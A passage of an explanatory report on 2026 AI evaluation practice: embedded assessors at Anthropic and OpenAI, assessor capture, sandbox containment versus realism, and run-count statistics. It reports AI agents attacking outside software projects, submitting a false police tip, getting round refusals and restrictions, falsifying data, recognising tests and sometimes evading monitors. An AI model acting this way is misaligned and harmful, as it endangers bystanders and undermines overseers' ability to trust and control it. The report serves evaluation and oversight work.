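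In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company cannot veto what METR publishes.

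OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a firm that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training.

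| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace; its criteria exclude evaluators that depend on it financially | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI supplies it with computing power, devices and workspace |
| Who chooses the questions? | Amodei promised a broad remit covering safety practices, incidents and training | Each assessor has an agreed topic; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
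| What access? | Employee-like access for six people | Selected models, records and staff; Apollo has six people for four months, Transluce has six weeks |
| Who may redact or delay? | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Who may publish? | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors, but Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

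OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

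Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices but thinks OpenAI is backing away from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

The restriction on internal models is the most worrying of these terms. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public won't learn what it finds, although a model of that kind did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an alarming result should still reach people outside the company's management. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot. It will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused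 and how that affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to think harder before refusing.

Goodfire's work is valuable but is hardly an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. (Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.)

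Anthropic's arrangement is clearly better on access and publication. But OpenAI's involves several groups with different methods, so they are less likely to all overlook the same problem. Anthropic has other evaluators too, including SecureBio and Accenture, but they get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors need employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI announced on 9 October, five weeks before it named its assessors, that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

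OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

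Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know, and enforcing such a rule can frighten staff even when the company does it honestly. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what information was involved and what the rules allowed. But the effect on other employees depends little on who was right, because anyone who watched colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR has a reason to be guarded with the next assessor.

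The November agreements limit contact between assessors and OpenAI employees, at least for Apollo Research. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

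Clear rules could protect employees from accusations like the one the three researchers faced, and the confirmation requirement should keep office rumours out of the reports. But these conditions also make it hard for employees to speak to an assessor in confidence. Assessors most need to hear from employees who think managers are ignoring a danger, and those employees are unlikely to want their managers told about the conversation. Anthropic's agreement on the incident investigation handles this better because it expressly permits employees to share confidential information with METR. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider OpenAI's conditions unacceptable.

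### Goodwill, small numbers and the risk of capture

An assessor is captured when it starts to serve the interests of the organisation it is supposed to check. This may happen without a bribe, just because the assessor works in the company's offices, makes friends there and depends on the company's permission to continue.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself. He also thinks METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it.

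The charge about social ties is serious, and disclosing them doesn't solve the problem. METR's best defence is that its published work has probably been more critical than a captured assessor's would be. It contradicted OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and suggested in November that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

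METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion on risk in all three of the 2026 reviews described here, as it had in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It may well have been right every time, but nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to carry on, which is when independence would matter most.

Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Charnock and colleagues cite American laws that provide for on-site inspection in banking and nuclear power, and nothing similar protects METR's place at Anthropic. They propose that assessors take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board, and eventually to a government body. Apollo Research admits in *Principles for Embedded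 Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

Few organisations can do this work, also. METR has tested models before release, reviewed risk reports, investigated incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and arranged to assess models inside both companies. If METR misses a kind of problem, both companies' safety claims will have the same gap, much as Irregular's mistake affected several developers. METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with both companies, because they supply much of what it studies.

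Assessors get little formal scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. This overseer would be able to withdraw an assessor's accreditation. For now, the measures are voluntary. Transluce will document the conditions of its pilot using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can see how independent the pilot was.

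Protecting a developer's secrets can reduce assessors' independence. People who work on site are likely to come across sensitive information by accident, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors and limiting what they can take away. But a company that supervises an assessor's searches can see which problems the assessor is getting close to finding. Another body might supervise instead, or the company's security staff could keep the supervision records from the managers under review.

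Giving assessors less access would lower the risk of capture, but it would limit them again to short tests of nearly finished models, which gave little warning of the summer's attacks. Closer access is probably worth the risk if the terms improve. A developer should not be able to end an assessment because it dislikes the results, and more than one organisation should examine the most important questions. Assessors should also be free to report every request that the developer refuses, as Transluce can.

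Developers are unlikely to give up the power to end an assessment unless a law makes them. Illinois has gone part of the way with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on frontier AI. Charnock and colleagues list the law among the regulatory requirements for outside evaluation. It prevents these developers from going without an auditor, though they still do the hiring.

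## Testing under the new rules, September to December 2026: realism against containment

Even when an assessor has good access, someone has to decide how much of the real world an agent can reach during a test. By September 2026, the new written rules mostly called for keeping agents offline unless testers could justify a connection, but they didn't cover what a test loses when the agent is offline. AISI and Anthropic soon had to work that out themselves, and their answers depended on the kind of test.

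### What isolation costs

Connecting a test to an outside system makes it more realistic, but the agent could then harm someone outside the test. Removing the connection removes that danger, but an agent that can't download a tool or look up a newly published flaw may score lower than a real attacker's agent would. It may also recognise the sealed environment as a test and behave differently.

Both effects mainly weaken reassuring results. An agent that breaks into a network without internet access clearly has the ability, but if it fails, testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded with access. Similarly, an agent that stays within its scope in a sealed test may do so only in tests. An attack in a sealed test is harder to dismiss, even if the agent writes that its surroundings are fake.

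Isolation therefore weakens a test only a little if the tester wants to show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but a lot if the tester wants to show that it can't or wouldn't.

In an open test, outsiders bear much of the risk. The programmer whose project an agent tried to corrupt in July had not agreed to take part in AISI's research. But if a sealed test misses a dangerous ability and the developer releases the model, it could endanger far more people, so sealed testing isn't necessarily safer for the public.

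### Agents without the internet, and with it

Keeping agents offline protects bystanders even if the model misbehaves and the monitor misses it. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Testers can load many of the tools an agent needs into the sandbox beforehand, so the agent may lose little ability by being offline.

But isolation doesn't hide that a test is under way. In April AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. An agent that knows it is running on AISI's machines has good reason to suspect a test.

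The main argument for monitored internet access is that real attackers and many customers' agents have the internet. For that reason, AISI restricted such access after its incident rather than abolishing it. Monitored access depends on a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect. A monitor that only alerts a person may be too slow, because an agent can send an email before anyone reads the alert.

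Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

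Anthropic described the impact as minimal. It nevertheless suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

That was probably the right decision. Submitting a form takes no hacking ability, so a small model can do it, and filters built to block hacking would probably not have been triggered. Anthropic's August conditions had covered only cyber tests with reduced safeguards, but the false tip showed that an ordinary test also needs containment if the agent can submit a form on a real site. The people at risk were the websites' operators, detectives who might have wasted time on the tip, and anyone a more believable tip might have implicated.

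Because the websites were real, these cases are evidence that such actions can happen outside a simulation. They can't show how often customers' agents do such things, since those agents have different instructions and more safeguards.

The suspension also has a drawback. Customers use Claude on live websites, and if Anthropic doesn't test new models there, some problems will first appear in customers' work. Anthropic could recover some of the lost evidence by closely monitoring early use, but only after release.

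### AISI simulates every action

AISI had already tried a design that put no outsiders at risk. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the institute tested whether the model would attack strangers' software as Mythos 5 had in July. AISI simulated every action with Petri, so the agent could not reach a real network or deceive a real programmer (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

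Each scenario presented a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been enabled by accident. AISI asked the model only to complete the exercise, and any outside software project was out of scope. OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs in UK AISI simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 fewer times. Astra typically wrote malicious code for someone else's project and submitted it under invented identities. It sometimes sent harmless contributions first, and in some runs it disputed correct security reviews.

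Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, includes similar earlier results from AISI. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the stated scope didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when it ruled the internet out.

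The 12% and 29.2% figures are for the same model and the same kind of attack. AISI may have changed its scenarios or its definition of an attack between the two sets of results. Both figures depend on the test set-up as well as on Astra, so comparisons between models in the same set-up are more useful than the percentages themselves.

Astra also tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time. The test always replied with an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and 27% of the time Astra went ahead, sometimes after noting that no human had written the message. The ambiguous reply makes the test a little harsh, but an agent that knows it needs permission to attack a stranger shouldn't treat an automated message as a yes.

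The test can't show whether Astra would do this to a real project. The model often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that no real people are involved, the rates are much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world, as AISI acknowledges. AISI also tested only a narrow range of misconduct.

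In cyber testing, Petri also measures what an agent tries to do but can't show whether an attack would have worked, because the attack succeeds if the simulating model writes that it did. To measure ability, testers still need cyber ranges, which run real software on virtual machines.

AISI tested Astra before release and found serious misconduct. OpenAI still released the model to customers, with added filters and monitoring, and included the 12% result in its system card.

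### Relying on better-behaved models

Developers could also try to make their models behave well enough that containment matters less. OpenAI considers alignment the main way to prevent harm from its models and thinks nothing can replace it. Anthropic writes that Claude should ultimately behave well even when other protections fail. Both companies are right that behaviour matters, because bystanders depend on it once an agent has escaped its sandbox and got past the monitors.

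After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether agents stay within their authorised targets. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4%. Astra also considered contacting other agents in under 4% of runs, compared with 43% of a sample for GPT-5.6 Sol.

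That is a large improvement, but Astra attacked strangers' projects in 29.2% of AISI's simulations despite its clean record in OpenAI's test. OpenAI did not train Astra on that test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave test infrastructure alone but not outsiders' projects. In another OpenAI test, where workplace software refused an action, Astra still tried to get round the refusal in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the zero in the first test doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

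Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. However, Astra's written reasoning showed that it was aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

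Better conduct is a valuable last protection, but relying on it instead of containment would also be circular. Testing is partly meant to find out whether a model behaves well, so testers can't assume that it does when they design the sandbox. Some capability tests also use a version without refusal training, which may behave worse than the version meant for release.

### How many clean runs are enough

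Claims that a model is well behaved often rest on a count of runs in which nothing went wrong, which is weaker evidence than it seems. UK AISI gave the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved in its July test, which leaves 44 of the 122 runs for the other five, an average of about nine each.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Observed rate | True rates compatible with the data (95% confidence) |
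|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | About 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | About 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 7% |

To derive the 7%, suppose that an agent has the same probability *p* of misbehaving in every run and that the runs don't affect one another. The probability of one clean run is 1 − *p*, so the probability of 44 in a row is (1 − *p*)^44. The highest rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 44 clean runs only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^44 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.066, or about one run in 15. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean runs, gives 3/44, or 6.8%.

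Even that limit applies only to the five models as a group. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. Only Mythos 5 clearly differs from the rest, and the data can't show that the five were better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had the only bad run among the six models' 79 runs, but a single bad run assigned at random would have been GPT-5.6 Sol's 44% of the time.

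Ruling out rare misconduct takes far more runs. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, because 3/30,000 is 1 in 10,000. In July Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 70,000 clean runs.

Developers already run simple tests that often, but long tests on a cyber range cost much more. AISI's median cost for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on its hardest range was $168, so 30,000 such runs would cost about $5 million.

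Testing on the open internet could also harm outsiders. If the true rate of harmful runs were 1 in 10,000, a tester would expect three in the 30,000 runs. Running them in a sealed environment avoids this harm but makes a clean result less reassuring. If the model recognises the environment as a test, 30,000 clean runs put a limit only on how often it misbehaves when it recognises a test, and adding more runs wouldn't change that.

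The choice of tasks also limits what tests can predict. Barnett and Thiergart note that test results support statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but that it is unclear how well they carry over to other contexts. For example, testers could not have predicted a false tip to the police from thousands of hacking exercises in which the model behaved well.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. In July they weren't, because some agents used what an earlier one had left on GitHub. UK AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single line of activity by one agent. The nine bad runs may therefore include fewer than nine independent decisions to misbehave, so the true range for Mythos 5 is probably wider than the table shows.

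Clean runs are also less informative when agents can influence one another, because hundreds of runs may then go wrong at once after months without a problem. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face after other agents had set up a message board. Even a long series of clean runs from before the board existed would have been a poor guide to what agents did once they could read it.

Runs that share a task can also be dependent, even without any contact between them. Suppose a tester's 30,000 runs consist of 300 tasks repeated 100 times each. If the model's conduct depended entirely on the task, all 100 repeats of a task would go the same way, and the tester would have only 300 independent observations. The upper limit would then be 1%, a hundred times higher than the simple calculation gives. A tester who wants a meaningful limit on rare misconduct should therefore vary the tasks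 widely and erase anything one agent leaves behind before the next starts.

### Zero Energy

Demonstrating an ability takes far fewer runs, provided the model succeeds most of the time. On 1 December AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had been through a security review. Most hacking exercises contain a planted weakness, so solving one shows only that a model can find something a person put there.

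GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the runs are independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes imply a true success rate of at least 78%, by the same method as before. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

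In April no model had reliably finished even The Last Ones, AISI's small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the new models can compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes its designers had not built in. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, which the company gives to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

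A set-up error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended, so the test doesn't show that they could have broken in without it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded. The safeguards were also off, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version.

The network in Zero Energy also had no active defenders. This may matter because, of three skills tested in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra had improved least at avoiding detection. It scored 52% on that skill, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on network attack tasks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%.

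Irregular had also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two may define "hardened" differently. But anyone who took Irregular's finding as a limit on what Astra could do against well-protected networks would have been too optimistic.

The break-ins put nobody outside at risk, because the network was simulated. The danger would have come from an agent leaving the range, and containment matters more for models this good at breaking into networks than it did for earlier ones. The test also gave defenders a useful warning. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

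Zero Energy suggests that the conflict between realism and containment is narrower than it first appears. Testers can build a better-protected network and simulated defenders inside a sealed range, and both would make a test more realistic without putting anyone at risk. The outside world is harder to reproduce, with its working websites, public software and people who don't know a test is going on.

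### Copying the outside world

Testers could build private copies of the services that agents use most, such as a code-sharing site and a software registry. An agent could then download tools, open accounts and publish software without reaching real people, while other AI models played the site's users. In July, a copy of GitHub would have given AISI's agents many of their tools and contained most of the misconduct.

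The copy has to be convincing, and OpenAI has some of the best evidence on whether that is possible. To predict how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra replace that turn. An AI model simulated the results of Astra's actions, using a reconstructed copy of the files.

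OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the simulated records were hard, but not impossible, to tell from real ones.

Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several different models produced the original records, so some of that gap may be due to the models rather than the simulation. Astra's 9.6% is far below the 89% of runs in AISI's October study in which it wrote that results were fabricated, although the two studies measured slightly different things. A test that reuses real work may be harder for models to recognise than an invented one.

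In the replays, Astra received 34 flags for misconduct that a user would strongly object to, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned being in a test, Astra's advantage remained about the same. This is better evidence of improved conduct than the clean result in the hacking test, because Astra's advantage doesn't seem to come from recognising a test. Neither model received a flag in the most serious category, for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, that suggests a rate below about 1 in 18,000, assuming the monitor would have recognised such a plan.

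Replays have limits too. They need records of real work, and because each covers only one turn, they could easily miss misconduct that develops over a day or more, as Mythos 5's did. Testers could replay the summer's incidents, as Anthropic and AISI have done, but Anthropic has published one of those transcripts, and it may end up in future models' training data.

Convincing copies may also lead models to mistake real systems for copies. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model on the real internet concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It had poor grounds for that conclusion, but later models will have better grounds if developers routinely build realistic replicas. Testers should therefore keep checking whether models avoid harm when they can't tell a copy from the real thing.

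### Permitted connections and staged access

When something is impractical to copy, a tester can allow a few narrow connections to the real version, as AISI's new controls do. Read-only connections would have prevented the false police tip and most of the trouble on GitHub.

A short list of permitted connections gives agents fewer opportunities, but the tester still has to maintain each connection and watch it as closely as the rest of the sandbox. OpenAI's agents needed only one, the software server, to reach the internet.

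Testers can also open access in stages, starting offline, moving on to a simulation of the outside world, and allowing a few live runs only if an important question remains. After Zero Energy, for instance, testers would have little reason to give GPT-6.2 Astra internet access just to see whether it could break into the same network, because it had already succeeded every time. Live access is most useful when a model fails offline and somebody intends to rely on that failure, for example when deciding to release it with weaker safeguards.

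The simulated stage can also keep the worst-behaved models away from real systems. At the rate seen in July, Mythos 5 would have had about a 94% chance of taking an unsanctioned action at least once in a dozen live runs. The model attacked outsiders in most of the simulations that Anthropic and AISI later built, so a simulated stage would probably have kept it offline. For a model that misbehaves once in 23,500 runs, the chance of an unsanctioned action in a dozen live runs is about 1 in 2,000.

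A dozen runs would also be enough to show that a model can do a task most of the time, but too few to show that misconduct is rare. A tester therefore could not use them to justify thousands of unsupervised runs later.

### People watching live

Live human supervision suits this kind of small final stage but would be impractical for large numbers of runs. Even if every run were as quick as the fastest one on Zero Energy, 30,000 runs would take about 159,000 hours, or roughly 80 years of full-time work for one person watching one run at a time.

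AI monitors can watch that many runs. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its summer incidents. But it tested them on incidents it already understood, and newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is often shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and leaves out more of the evidence a monitor needs. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

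This is a bigger problem for judging a model's motives than for protecting outsiders. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. A tester could therefore hold every message, upload or new account until a monitor or a person approves it. In most cyber tests, these actions should be rare enough for a person to review, even when nobody could watch the whole run.

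Agents may help with this. Astra usually asked for permission in AISI's simulations, and a person who answered "no" might have prevented many of the attacks that followed an automated reply. OpenAI has found that in ordinary office tasks, instructions about when to seek approval reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

Human approval interferes with tests of conduct, because the tester no longer sees what the agent would have done if nobody had answered its request. It interferes less with capability tests, where the tester can refuse an action against a real person and let the agent continue inside the range.
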